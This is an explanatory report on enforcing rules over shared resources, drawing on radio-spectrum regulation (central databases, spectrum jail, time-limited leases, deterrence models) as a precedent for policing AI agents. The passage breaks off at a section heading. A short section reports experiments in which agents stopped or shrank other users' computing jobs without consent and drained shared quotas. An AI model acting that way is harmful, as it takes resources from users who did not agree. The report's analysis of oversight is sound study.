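# Policing autonomous agents that share a common resource: lessons from radio spectrum

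## Why shared resources need policing, and why radio is a useful case

A common resource, such as a fishery, reservoir or road, is one that many parties can use, but each party's use leaves less for the others. Each user gains from taking a little more and bears only part of the loss, so users can deplete a resource they all want to preserve. Voluntary restraint rarely solves this, because a user who holds back leaves more for those who do not. Communities and governments therefore police common resources by watching for overuse, finding out who is responsible and penalizing them.

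An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions with little human direction. Agents from many makers increasingly draw on the same websites, computing budgets and power supplies. Radio regulators have faced a similar problem since the 2000s with devices from rival manufacturers that choose their own frequencies. Their rules, and the arguments over them, are the nearest thing to a worked-out precedent for policing AI agents.

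### Radio spectrum as a common resource

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that people use to send signals through the air. A frequency band is a continuous stretch of that range. Two transmitters can use the same band without trouble if they are far enough apart or operate at different times. If they are close together and transmit at once, a receiver tuned to one picks up both, and it can't recover the message when the unwanted signal is strong enough. The damage occurs at the receiver, so the operator of the interfering transmitter may see no sign of it. Woyach (2013) points out in *Building trust into light-handed regulations for cognitive radio* that digital television reception drops off sharply below a certain signal-to-noise ratio.

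Harmful interference is a transmission that disrupts another user's radio service by more than the rules allow. Some interference is unavoidable in any shared band, so a regulator has to decide how much a service must tolerate. Unlike a fish stock, spectrum recovers as soon as a transmitter stops. Unused capacity can't be saved for later, so regulators worry about idle frequencies as well as crowded ones.

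Disputes over sharing are usually between two kinds of user. An incumbent is a user whose right to the resource came first and whom the rules protect, such as a television station or a military radar. An entrant is a newer user whom the regulator admits on condition that it does not harm the incumbent. Radio papers call them the primary and the secondary user.

### Licences, certification and complaints

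In radio's early days, anyone with the equipment and know-how could broadcast, and hardly anyone enforced the few rules, according to Murtazashvili, Palida and Weiss in *Institutional Diversity in Spectrum Sharing*. As popular frequencies filled up, broadcasters formed associations and pressed Congress for a more effective system. The Radio Act of 1927 created a federal commission, and its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has regulated most American spectrum since 1934.

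The traditional regime gives each licence holder a private block of spectrum. The regulator marks out a range of frequencies, an area and a period, and leaves empty margins around them because radio signals spill over. It decides what kind of service may use the block and assigns the block to a company. Each device must then be certified, which means tested and approved, before anyone may sell or use it. After that, the regulator leaves the company alone unless somebody complains.

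This worked because a laboratory could easily measure whether a device transmitted only inside its assigned block and below a set power. Interference between networks was rare, and Woyach describes the remaining cases as mainly individual infractions and malfunctioning devices. Each company had to resolve any interference among its own devices within its block.

A slow complaint procedure was therefore acceptable. A network operator notices a problem and reports it, the FCC sends a van with a directional antenna to find the source, and a cease-and-desist order or a fine may follow. Woyach estimates that the whole process takes anywhere from days to years. The FCC has 13 field offices to cover the country. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Launches Online Portal* (2019), a notice on complaints from public-safety bodies and companies, gives a field office one calendar day to make first contact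 in high-priority cases, two business days in medium-priority cases and five in low-priority ones. These limits apply only to the first reply, which may just be a request for more information, and the FCC tells complainants to try to settle the matter privately beforehand. For industrial equipment that disturbs radio services, the FCC's *Report of interference investigation* (2020) allows 30 days for an interim report and 60 for a final one, and officials can extend the 60-day deadline.

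Exclusive blocks waste a lot of spectrum. A licence has to cover the holder's busiest hour, which leaves much of the block idle the rest of the time. Woyach cites an estimate that users occupy, on average, only 5% of the usable spectrum at any given place and time. The estimate is more than a decade old, but it explains why regulators began looking for ways to let entrants use the gaps.

### What certification cannot show

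A cognitive radio looks for unused frequencies and moves onto them. It chooses frequencies in seconds from local evidence, whereas the regulator used to assign them for years at a time. Certification can still establish how one such radio responds to a given signal on a test bench, but not how a network of them will behave wherever its owner puts it.

Woyach gives the example of a group of radios that measure the local television signal, pool their results and transmit only if they conclude that the tower is far away. Pooling makes the judgement more reliable in most places. But if all the radios are behind the same building, none of them detects the tower, and they interfere with viewers who can receive the signal. Every radio has worked as designed, and no laboratory test can rule out this failure because it depends on where the radios are. The reverse case is just as difficult for a certifier.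 A network in shielded underground rooms could use television frequencies directly beneath a tower without harming anyone, but the same equipment above ground would cause serious interference.

Regulators can respond by requiring each device to be safe on its own, whatever its surroundings. The FCC did this when it opened unused television channels to new users. A device that relied on its own measurements had to detect television signals as weak as −114 dBm, about four millionths of a billionth of a watt. This allowed for buildings or bad luck weakening the signal that reached the device, but it also led devices to treat occupied and empty channels alike. Woyach reports that the rule left almost none of the unused spectrum available.

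Responding to complaints is not enough either. Inspectors who arrive a week after a complaint can deal with a broken transmitter that stays where it is, but they can do little about a device that has since changed frequency many times, or about many devices that each obey the limits and cause harm only in total.

### AI agents on shared capacity

AI agents cause the same problem with other resources, most visibly websites. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the company DataDome showing that traffic from AI agents rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Site owners pay for the servers, and *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) describes a surge in automated visits that brings them no new revenue.

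Computing quotas behave more like a classic commons. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a team of agents that share a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. No agent has a reason to conserve credits, so the pool runs out well before the daily reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. The study describes the same pattern where agents manage physical systems that draw on a reservoir or a power line. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models a harsher version, in which a server cuts everyone's allocation when it receives too many requests for computing power.

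Experiments suggest that the losses can be large, though overuse is only part of the cause. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), 4 to 16 simulated researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages, teams running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result. A single Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. In the larger teams, many agents never acted, which a penalty for overuse would not fix. Other behaviour looked more like an offence. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher in total than runs of the same scenario without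 it, so the case against interference rests on the harm to the users whose jobs are stopped or shrunk.

Certification has limits for AI agents, as it does for radios. Reid and colleagues warn that agents which each pass a safety test do not necessarily make a safe system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, with a safety target and a cost target that no solution could meet together. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested. A developer could not have predicted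 these differences from single-agent tests. The teams had a common goal and were not competing for a resource, so the results are evidence about the limits of testing agents individually, not about overuse of a shared resource.

Agents can also fail together, like the radios behind one building. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) notes that agents built from the same model may interpret a shared message the same way, so their seemingly independent choices may be linked. Agents from different makers pose another problem because hardly anyone tests them together. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva found no framework that required or enabled AI laboratories to run such tests.

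### Detection, attribution and sanction

If no test before release can settle the matter, somebody has to police behaviour afterwards. That takes three steps: detection (noticing that harm has occurred), attribution (linking the harm to the party that caused it) and sanction (penalising that party). *Toward Automated Enforcement of Radio Interference*, by Bustamante, Das and colleagues, divides attribution into gathering evidence and ruling on liability, because tracing a signal to a transmitter does not yet prove a breach of the sharing agreement.

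The steps depend on one another. The catch rate, written P_catch, is the probability that the enforcer identifies and punishes a rule-breaker for an offence. A failure of detection or of attribution lowers it equally. If G is the gain from one offence and S is the cost of the sanction to the offender, a user who weighs the two will obey when

P_catch × S > G

Suppose an entrant gains ten minutes of extra transmission each time it transmits over an incumbent, and the regulator catches one offence in five. If the sanction is a period of enforced silence, it must last more than 50 minutes to deter the entrant, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the regulator catches only one offence in fifty, the minimum rises to 500 minutes, more than eight hours.

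Wrongful punishment raises the required penalty further. The wrongful punishment rate, P_wrong, is the probability that the enforcer punishes a rule-abiding user for harm it did not cause. Because users who obey the rules also risk punishment, (P_catch − P_wrong) × S must exceed G to deter cheating. With a catch rate of 0.02 and a wrongful punishment rate of 0.01, the silence has to last more than 1,000 minutes. At that length, an honest entrant would lose an average of ten minutes each time it declined to cheat, as much as a cheat gains from an offence. Severe penalties can make up for poor attribution, but much of the punishment then falls on honest users.

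Slow enforcement also makes penalties less effective. An entrant that gains ten minutes from each offence and offends ten times a day will have gained 3,000 minutes if it goes unchallenged for 30 days. A penalty scaled to a single offence is trivial by comparison.

The condition also assumes that the offender is making a choice, but much interference is not deliberate. Bustamante and colleagues distinguish unavoidable clashes between users who are trying to comply, deliberate violations by rogue users, hardware or software faults, and errors in the rules themselves, which cause harm even when both sides comply. Deterrence applies most directly to rogue users, but they also have the most reason to hide, which lowers the catch rate where it is needed most.

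### Before or after the fact

Enforcement can prevent harm beforehand, through permissions, exclusion zones or technical limits, or it can detect harm afterwards and penalise whoever caused it. Lawyers and economists call these ex ante and ex post enforcement. The traditional radio regime always combined them, with certification beforehand and the complaint procedure afterwards.

Preventing interference in advance protects the incumbent, but the restrictions are usually designed for the worst case. To protect one weather-satellite station in Maryland, US authorities drew an exclusion zone with a radius of 126 kilometres, which Bustamante and colleagues note shuts entrants out of Washington, Baltimore and Richmond. Punishing violations afterwards leaves harmless uses alone, but the incumbent suffers some harm and finding culprits costs money. Bustamante and colleagues argue that the right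 mixture depends on relative cost, so a regulator can relax its advance restrictions further as violations become cheaper to trace and settle.

There are four competing positions on that mixture. Supporters of central permission want entrants to ask a central database before using the resource, and the database could refuse or withdraw permission. Supporters of freedom backed by sanctions, including Woyach, would let entrants find their own openings and put those that cause harm in "spectrum jail", which bars a radio from transmitting on any of its frequencies for a set time. Supporters of self-policing, who draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on common resources, would rely more on users' own agreements and on peer punishment, meaning sanctions that users impose on one another without a central authority. Incumbents who object to sharing would rather keep entrants out, because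 they suffer the interference if any of these arrangements fails.

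## The case for permission from a central database

A central database lets the regulator supervise whoever grants permission instead of judging each device in advance or tracking it down after it has caused harm.

The United States has run the fullest trial of this idea in the 3.5 GHz band (3550 to 3700 MHz), where commercial networks share frequencies with naval radar under rules that the FCC adopted in 2015. The FCC calls the arrangement the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) and each database a Spectrum Access System.

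### Why make entrants ask first

The FCC can supervise a handful of companies more easily than hundreds of thousands of radios. *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 six companies had FCC authorisation to run a database for the 3.5 GHz band, and that together they managed more than 400,000 devices. The federal rules, *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (eCFR, 2015), give each database operator a five-year term that the FCC may decline to renew. They also require operators to follow the FCC's enforcement instructions and, on request, to confirm that the devices in a given area have shut down or changed frequency.

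Requiring radios to get permission before transmitting also makes them easier to certify. A laboratory only has to establish that a radio reports its position, stays silent without permission and stops when ordered. The harder judgement, whether it is safe to transmit, moves to the database, where an operator can correct a mistake for every device at once.

A database operator can suspend every device that might be contributing to interference without first finding out which ones are responsible or whether there has been any harm. The rate at which violators are caught then matters only for owners who evade the system, for example by tampering with a radio or registering a false location.

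Databases can also hold information that an entrant cannot discover. A satellite earth station in this band only receives, so a radio that listens for other users will not detect it. A radio also cannot determine how much its own signal adds to everybody else's. The 3.5 GHz rules limit the combined power that reaches an earth station from all devices on its frequencies within 150 kilometres, and calculating that total requires a list of those devices.

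### How a device gets permission

The 3.5 GHz rules divide users into three tiers. Incumbents, mainly military radars and some satellite earth stations, come first. Companies with priority access licences come second. Each licence covers a 10 MHz channel in one county for ten years, and the FCC auctioned more than 20,000 of them for $4.6 billion in 2020, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* (2026). The lowest tier, general authorised access, is open to almost anyone with a certified device, but its users have no protection from one another. They may also use a licensed channel wherever the licence holder is not using it. If a licence holder's device fails to contact the database for seven days, the area around it no longer counts as in use.

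A new device first registers with the database by sending its position, accurate to 50 metres horizontally and three metres vertically, along with its antenna height, serial number and the user's contact details. High-power models need a professional installer, who may supply the position. The database operator checks the device's identification number against the FCC's list of certified equipment. If the registered details change, the device normally has 60 seconds to report the change.

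The device then requests a grant, which reserves a block of 5 to 150 MHz at a stated power. The database approves or rejects the request depending on what nearby incumbents need. In an example from Google Cloud, which runs one of the databases, one 10 MHz channel allows 30 dBm per megahertz and the next allows only 27. A device that requests both must keep to the lower limit, which is about half the power of the higher one.

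A device with a grant can transmit only while it has a current approval, which it gets by sending repeated requests called heartbeats. Google's database has a suggested interval of 60 seconds for devices that are near a radar zone and use the lower 100 MHz of the band, and each approval lasts four minutes. Away from the radar zones, the interval is 30 minutes and approval lasts six hours. The database can respond to a heartbeat by renewing permission, suspending it or ending the grant. A device that gets no response, for example because its connection is broken, tries again after 30 seconds and must stop transmitting when its last approval runs out.

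Because the databases cannot look up where naval ships are, private companies run coastal sensors that detect radar. The rules bar both the sensors and the databases from storing information about the position or movement of military systems. When a sensor detects a radar, it activates a "dynamic protection area" around the place where the radar may be operating. Within 300 seconds, the database operator must confirm that the affected devices have stopped transmitting or moved to a free channel. Each device has 60 seconds to comply with an order to stop or move, and the phones and other equipment connected to it have ten seconds.

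Only the devices on a "move list" have to stop transmitting. The operators calculate this list in advance so that the combined signal of the remaining devices stays within the radar's limit. At some military sites, the trigger is instead a reservation. The armed forces reserve frequencies for test and training ranges through an online calendar, which the databases check regularly, as the FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024) explains. Eleven ground-based radar sites are protected at all times.

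Since several companies run databases, they have to reconcile their records. The *Coordinated Periodic Activities Policy* (2018) of the WInnForum, an industry body that writes technical standards for the band, describes the procedure. Every 24 hours, at an agreed time, each operator copies its full record of active devices and grants. It then downloads the other operators' copies and the latest FCC records, and cancels conflicting grants, such as those of a device that has obtained permission from two databases at once.

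Each operator then runs the same calculations on the same data to set power levels and update the move lists, and all of them apply the results at the same time. After another 300 seconds, each may approve new grants from its own share of the remaining interference allowance. Competitors therefore have to exchange data every day, without having to negotiate over individual devices.

### The television-band and 6 GHz databases

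The television-band database is simpler because television towers do not move. A device sends its position, receives a list of available channels and power limits, and chooses a channel. The system has no sensors and no five-minute deadline to vacate. Most devices must check again every hour, according to the FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Device Operations in the Television Bands* (2023). Before 2022, they had to check once a day. In 2015 the FCC told database operators to alert devices whenever a licensed wireless microphone needed a channel, but it waived the requirement after objections that it was too burdensome and later replaced it with the hourly check. The database also relied on users to register honestly, and some entered false details.

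Wi-Fi shares the 6 GHz band with incumbents, mainly fixed microwave links. Standard-power access points must fetch a list of permitted frequencies at least once a day from a database called an Automated Frequency Coordination system, but low-power indoor access points can operate without consulting it. In January 2026 the FCC proposed higher power limits for indoor access points under the database's control, according to *Wireless Roundup (April 2026)*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. The higher limits would give manufacturers a reason to accept central permission even for indoor equipment that could operate without it.

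### The operating record at 3.5 GHz

The number of active devices in the 3.5 GHz band roughly tripled between April 2021 and July 2024, rising by 270,621 to 400,403. *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data from April 2021 to July 2024* (Boulware and Romaniello, 2024), the source of these figures, is a government report based on the operators' quarterly data. About half of the devices were in counties where radar activity can interrupt service, so the risk of interruption has not kept users away. About 71% of the devices had only the lowest tier of access.

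Growth has since slowed. Muller's *CBRS By the Numbers* reports 423,016 devices on 30 September 2025, only 3% more than a year earlier. Muller heads RED Technologies, one of the database operators. An industry report in June 2026 counted more than 442,000. These counts don't measure how intensively people use the band. Participants in a 2026 Technology Policy Institute panel could not agree on a benchmark for success, and one called on the operators to release their coverage maps.

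Claims that the Navy has suffered no interference come mainly from industry. At the same panel, Mary Claire York of NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, said there had been "no interference instances" while users shared the band with the Navy. Cable companies carry some of their mobile traffic in the band, so they have a stake in its reputation. In 2024, the FCC also described the protection areas as successful. But a lack of public reports of interference is weaker evidence than a measurement, especially when the operators of a military radar have reasons to keep its weaknesses secret.

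NIST's *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* describes a five-year project by the US standards agency to collect data on how well the arrangement works. *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* (Sanders and Schumann, August 2026) reports that the project's monitors had gathered more than 20 sensor-years of data. The team had also arranged for federal systems to trigger the protection areas in the harbours of Norfolk and San Diego, and had measured how commercial devices cleared the band. The presentation confirms that the devices responded, which is evidence that the order to vacate works in practice, but it gives no response times or failure rates.

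Outages are better documented, and the entrants have borne the harm. If a storm cuts off a coastal sensor, nobody can tell whether a radar is active, so the protection area switches on automatically and commercial devices can lose service. In April 2026, as a typhoon approached Guam, the database operator Federated Wireless warned that this could affect about 2,000 devices. The FCC's *Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) allowed the company to treat the protection areas as inactive while its sensors were out of contact. If the FCC or the military asked, the company had to activate them immediately.

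In July, a second FCC *Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) covered about 60,000 devices in the path of Tropical Storm Bertha. The FCC issued it two days after the storm's expected landfall, and the order cites 16 earlier waivers for severe weather since September 2022.

These waivers reverse the safeguard. The system should protect the radar when in doubt, but during a storm it protects the commercial networks, because people need them in an emergency. The National Football League also has a waiver, which lets coaches' communications continue if a stadium loses its internet connection during a game. Any permission system that becomes essential will face the same difficulty, because the regulator can still withdraw permission, but doing so harms more people as more come to depend on the service.

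Regulators also relaxed the protections in 2024. PolicyTracker, a spectrum news service, reports that a change in how the databases model interference shrank most dynamic protection areas. Separately, the FCC allowed devices away from federal operations to go 24 hours between renewals, up from 300 seconds. The OnGo Alliance (2025), the band's main advocacy group, claims the July 2024 changes improved "spectrum availability & stability" by 60–80%.

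That figure combines two different things in one percentage, and it comes from an organisation that promotes the band. The device counts show no corresponding surge, although better availability might mainly benefit devices already in place. Sanders and Schumann's project has modelled the devices' combined emissions under the old and new assumptions, which could help to show whether the smaller zones still protect the radars enough.

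### What central permission costs

A database relies on predictions of interference, and regulators tend to choose cautious ones. In 2023 the FCC refused to let television-band databases take hills and other terrain into account. It kept fixed separation distances because they had reliably prevented interference. Microsoft and wireless internet providers had argued that the fixed distances ruled out usable channels, while broadcasters feared that a more permissive method would disrupt reception. At 3.5 GHz, the FCC has acknowledged that some protections for radars may be stricter than those for the same radars in the neighbouring band. The 2024 changes also suggest either that the earlier zones were larger than necessary or that regulators have decided to accept more risk.

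Users who get permission seldom have to reduce their power by much. In September 2025, 97% of grants were within one decibel of the power requested, according to Muller. However, that figure leaves out rejected requests, as well as users who asked for less because they knew what the database would allow.

Buyers have also paid less for licences in the shared band. At the Technology Policy Institute's panel, the economist Paroma Sanyal said that licences at 3.5 GHz sold at auction for 22 cents per megahertz per person covered, compared with 73–74 cents in the neighbouring 3.45 GHz band. In earlier research, she attributed the gap less to sharing itself than to uncertainty about the interference rules and about how licence holders and the lowest tier would coexist.

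Speed is a more basic limit. WInnForum (2025) classifies sharing arrangements by response time, from hours or days to less than a second. The 3.5 GHz databases take minutes to respond. Suppose a channel is free for ten seconds at a time. A device that contacts its database every 60 seconds will miss most of these gaps. If it transmitted in one, it might take up to 300 seconds to clear the channel after the incumbent returned. The database therefore has to treat the channel as always occupied, even if the incumbent uses it only half the time.

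More frequent renewals would greatly increase the load on the databases. There were about 1.26 million grants in September 2025, and each needs its own heartbeat. If half of them renewed once a minute, the databases would have to process about 10,500 requests per second. Renewing once a second would raise that to more than 630,000. *A Study of Timing Constraints and SAS Overload of SAS-CBSD Protocol* examines how heartbeats and grant requests fail when one database serves too many devices. Some changes also have to wait for the daily reconciliation, however quickly a device communicates.

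Central permission also makes users dependent on companies that may leave. Google built the first prototype database for the band and helped develop its standards. It stopped accepting new customers on 10 June 2026 and will close the service on 10 June 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System (SAS) retirement*. Existing customers must move their devices to another operator before then. Michael Calabrese of the think tank New America, who worked with Google on the original proposal, told Neenan that the company knew from the start that running a database "would not be very profitable".

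Federated Wireless served far more devices than Google, despite Google's early role. Fierce Network put Federated's share at about 83% in June 2026, with 397,034 devices. Federated had reported a share of 75% in September 2025, which left a quarter for Google and all other operators combined. These figures are not fully consistent, since 397,034 is nearly 90% of the 442,000 devices that the industry report counted in the same week, but Google was well behind on any of them.

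This concentration weakens the argument that a few operators are easy to supervise, because a regulator has little leverage over an operator it can't easily replace. The FCC could decline to renew Federated's term, but most of the band's devices would then need a new database. Competitors would also need access to coastal sensors. Federated says that it alone has a sensor network covering the whole US coastline, and the FCC noted in 2024 that sensor companies do not have to serve other operators' databases.

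### A proposal for automated, auditable enforcement

When a database suspends a device, the owner may want to know why, and the regulator may want to check that the decision was justified. In September 2026, Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri (2026), in *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement*, proposed a system called SPECTRA-GOV that would turn spectrum rules into software and record the grounds for each decision. It starts from a registry of incumbents, each with a limit on the interference it can tolerate. For each incumbent, the software adds up the interference from all entrants on overlapping frequencies:

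I = G₁P₁ + G₂P₂ + … + GₙPₙ

P is an entrant's transmitting power and G is the fraction of it that reaches the incumbent. The sum of P × G over all entrants must not exceed the incumbent's limit minus a safety margin. If it does, the software suspends the largest contributor, then the next largest, until the sum is low enough.

Suppose the limit after the margin is 10 units and three entrants contribute 7, 4 and 2, for a total of 13. Suspending the first reduces the total to 6. The record would show each entrant's contribution, which one the software suspended and whether each would have complied on its own. Here all three would have, so the suspended entrant could see that it lost its permission because of the combined total.

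All the tests were computer simulations, with assumed interference limits and a simplified model of how signals travel. Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri ran 10,000 scenarios for each of seven levels or types of congestion. Interference stayed within the limit in more than 99% of scenarios for six of them. In the seventh, which placed a powerful transmitter within about two kilometres of the incumbent, the figure was 90%. A separate test compared different rules for granting permission in 2,000 heavily congested scenarios:

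| Rule | Incumbent protected | Entrants allowed to transmit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed licences | 100% | 49.97% |
| Approve or refuse all entrants together | 99.91% | 99.53% |
| Suspend the largest contributors | 100% | 89.43% |

Selective suspension protected the incumbent every time but shut out about one entrant in ten. An ordinary database with the same suspension rule got identical results, as Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri acknowledge, so their contribution is the record-keeping and the link between rules and decisions. In another test, the share of entrants allowed to transmit stayed at about 91% while the interference limit varied twelvefold, so the limit can't have caused most of the refusals. A more likely cause is a separate rule that excludes entrants within a set distance of an incumbent, the kind of blunt restriction that dynamic sharing is meant to reduce.

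The software took an average of 1.7 milliseconds to detect a violation and choose which entrants to suspend among 500. That time covers only computation. Sensors, network delays and the time a radio takes to stop probably account for most of the delay in a working system. The simulations left out entrants who try to game the rules. A real entrant could understate its power to avoid suspension, and the audit record would then contain a false explanation of the decision.

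## The case for freedom backed by punishment

Radios that find their own openings could use the short gaps that a central database leaves unused, if the threat of punishment keeps them from causing harm. *Crime and Punishment for Cognitive Radios* (Woyach, Sahai and colleagues, 2008) proposed spectrum jail as the punishment. Woyach then developed the idea into a mathematical model in her doctoral thesis at Berkeley, which Sahai supervised.

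The proposal greatly reduces what certification has to prove. In *A technical framework for light-handed regulation of cognitive radios*, Sahai, Woyach and colleagues (2009) require only that a radio carry an identifying pattern in its signal and obey orders to go to jail. Its maker decides how it finds free spectrum. A laboratory would approve a radio even if its sensors were poor, and the threat of jail would have to keep that radio from causing harm.

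### Operating tokens and jail tokens

The system keeps a database but leaves radios to find free channels. An entrant requests an operating token from the database, which permits its radio to look for a channel for a limited time. The radio can use its own sensors, readings pooled with other radios or information from a sensing company. If it interferes with an incumbent and the enforcer traces the harm to it, the database issues a jail token at its next request. The radio must then stay silent on all its bands until the jail token expires.

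This lets a slow database support fast sharing. Suppose an incumbent transmits in 30% of time steps, at random, and the database can send one message every ten steps. Even if the database had the incumbent's schedule in advance, it could release a block of ten steps only when all ten were empty. That happens 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), although the channel is idle 70% of the time. With an operating token, a radio with good sensors could use most of that 70% while the database still sent one message every ten steps.

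Woyach argues that a jail needs little extra equipment, because regulators already need a way to identify malfunctioning radios and switch them off.

### Time-limited leases

Chapin and Lehr, in *Time-Limited Leases For Innovative Radios*, propose a related safeguard: a right that lapses unless somebody renews it, like a trial version of a program. Each radio contains a small protected subsystem that has a clock and controls the transmitter's power and frequency. If no signed renewal arrives before the lease ends, the subsystem disables whatever the lease covered. The radio may still work, because a regulator could certify its simpler modes permanently and lease only the advanced ones.

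A radio with a lease stops transmitting if it receives no renewal. Operating tokens and the short approvals at 3.5 GHz work the same way. The obvious alternative is a "kill button", an order that shuts radios down, but it has to reach every radio. Some will be switched off or out of range when the order is sent, and may start transmitting later without having received it.

Chapin and Lehr mainly want regulators to be able to approve radios that are too complex to test fully. If a design fault emerges in the field, the regulator can refuse to renew the lease until the manufacturer corrects it. Leases would also make it easier to change the rules for a band, because old equipment could not keep transmitting under the old rules.

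Leases are suitable only when people can tolerate the harm for a while, such as limited interference with a non-essential commercial service. They are no substitute for thorough testing where a fault could disrupt life-critical communications. Leases also work only if investigators can trace the interference to the type of radio responsible. Spectrum jails have both limitations, since a sentence begins only after the harm has occurred and somebody has identified the culprit.

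### Why an entrant cheats always or never

Woyach's basic model has one incumbent, one entrant and a regulator. Time passes in steps, and the entrant wants to send as much data as it can. To cheat is to transmit without checking for the incumbent. The incumbent's signal doesn't harm the entrant, which is the worst case, because an entrant that suffered from collisions would have its own reason to avoid them. The model uses six quantities:

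| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P_tx | Probability that the incumbent transmits in a given step |
| P_catch | Probability that a cheating entrant goes to jail in a step when the incumbent transmits |
| P_wrong | The same probability for an honest entrant |
| C | Share of each step that an honest entrant spends checking for the incumbent |
| β | Capacity of the home band, where the shared band's capacity is 1 |
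| P_pen | Probability that an entrant in jail stays there for another step |

The mean sentence is 1/(1 − P_pen) steps. If P_pen is 0.9, for example, the average stay is ten steps.

Outside jail, a cheat sends one unit of data per step in the shared band. An honest entrant sends (1 − P_tx)(1 − C), because it waits for the incumbent and spends time checking. If q is the probability of going to jail in any one step, the entrant's share of time outside jail is

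(1 − P_pen) / (q + 1 − P_pen)

For a cheat, q is P_tx × P_catch. For an honest entrant, it is P_tx × P_wrong.

An entrant could also cheat some of the time, but Woyach proves that this never yields a higher average output than the better of two extremes, always cheating and never cheating. More cheating increases both the data sent outside jail and the time spent inside. Average output is therefore one straight-line function of the cheating rate divided by another. Over the possible range of cheating rates, this ratio either rises or falls throughout, so it is highest at one end.

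This simplifies the regulator's task, because it only has to make constant cheating unattractive. It also means that if a sentence is even slightly too short, an entrant that makes this calculation will cheat all the time.

### Why entrants need a home band

Suppose the shared band is the only one the entrant has. With very long sentences, both honest entrants and cheats spend nearly all their time in jail, so what matters is how much each can send between sentences. A cheat stays free for an average of 1/(P_tx × P_catch) steps and an honest entrant for 1/(P_tx × P_wrong). Honesty can pay better only if

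P_wrong / P_catch < (1 − P_tx)(1 − C)

A long enough sentence can deter cheating only if the ratio of the wrongful punishment rate to the catch rate is less than the share of time the incumbent is silent multiplied by the share of each step the entrant has left after checking. With a catch rate of 0.8 and a wrongful punishment rate of 0.05, the ratio is 0.0625. If the incumbent transmits half the time and the entrant spends a tenth of each step checking, the product is 0.45, so a long enough sentence will work. If the incumbent transmits 95% of the time, the product falls to 0.045 and no sentence is long enough.

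Poor sensors cause the same problem. An entrant that has to spend nearly all its time checking gains almost nothing from honesty, however quiet the incumbent is. This is a serious difficulty for a system that approves radios without testing their sensors.

Woyach's solution is to require every entrant to have a home band, meaning frequencies it may use without looking out for an incumbent. This could be an unlicensed band or one licensed to the entrant. An entrant that finds sharing too difficult can retreat to its home band, where, in the basic model, it can't go to jail. But an entrant jailed for cheating in the shared band loses its home band as well.

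The minimum sentence follows from comparing two choices. An entrant that stays in its home band sends β per step. A cheat that uses both bands sends 1 + β per step while it is free. Cheating is worse than staying at home if

(1 + β)(1 − P_pen) / (P_tx × P_catch + 1 − P_pen) < β

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and cancelling the term β(1 − P_pen) leaves

1 − P_pen < P_tx × P_catch × β

or, rearranged,

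P_pen > 1 − P_tx × P_catch × β

The mean sentence therefore has to exceed 1/(P_tx × P_catch × β).

This condition does not include C, because neither a cheat nor an entrant in its home band spends time checking. The regulator can therefore set a sentence that works for any sensor. The condition also omits P_wrong, because an entrant at home runs no risk of wrongful punishment. The regulator still has to decide which incumbents to protect. A sentence calculated for the least active of them will also protect busier ones.

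### A worked example

Suppose the home band has the same capacity as the shared band (β = 1), and the regulator wants to protect every incumbent that is active at least 20% of the time. With a catch rate of 0.8, 1 − P_pen must be below 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the mean sentence must exceed 6.25 steps. At exactly 6.25 steps, a cheat near the least active protected incumbent would spend half its time in jail. It would have twice the capacity for half the time, so it would do no better than if it had stayed in its home band.

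If the catch rate is only 0.4, the required mean sentence doubles to 12.5 steps.

The longer sentence also harms honest users. Suppose an honest entrant shares with an incumbent that is active half the time, and the wrongful punishment rate is 0.05. The entrant's chance of going to jail is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per step. It loses 0.025/(0.025 + 0.16), about 13.5%, of its time with the shorter sentence and 0.025/(0.025 + 0.08), about 24%, with the longer one. It is no more likely to go to jail, but it stays there longer because the regulator is worse at catching cheats.

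Better attribution would reduce these losses to about 3% and 6% if it lowered the wrongful punishment rate to 0.01. Woyach proves that as wrongful punishment and the overhead of checking approach zero, entrants can use all the gaps even if the sentence stays the same.

With the 6.25-step sentence, a catch rate of 0.8 and a wrongful punishment rate of 0.05, an entrant near the half-active incumbent has these choices:

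| Choice | Data sent per step |
|---|---|
| Cheat in the shared band and use the home band | 0.57 |
| Use only the home band | 1.00 |
| Share honestly, spending 10% of each step checking | 1.25 |
| Share honestly, spending 90% of each step checking | 0.91 |

A radio with good sensors does best by following the sharing rules, and one with poor sensors by staying in its home band. The regulator does not need to know which kind it has approved.

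The sentence must be longer if a token covers more channels or time slots. Suppose the token covers ten shared slots in addition to the home slot. A cheat near the least active protected incumbent would have an 83% chance of being caught during each token, but it would also gain ten times as much, so the mean sentence would have to be about 12 token periods.

### Incumbents that rarely transmit

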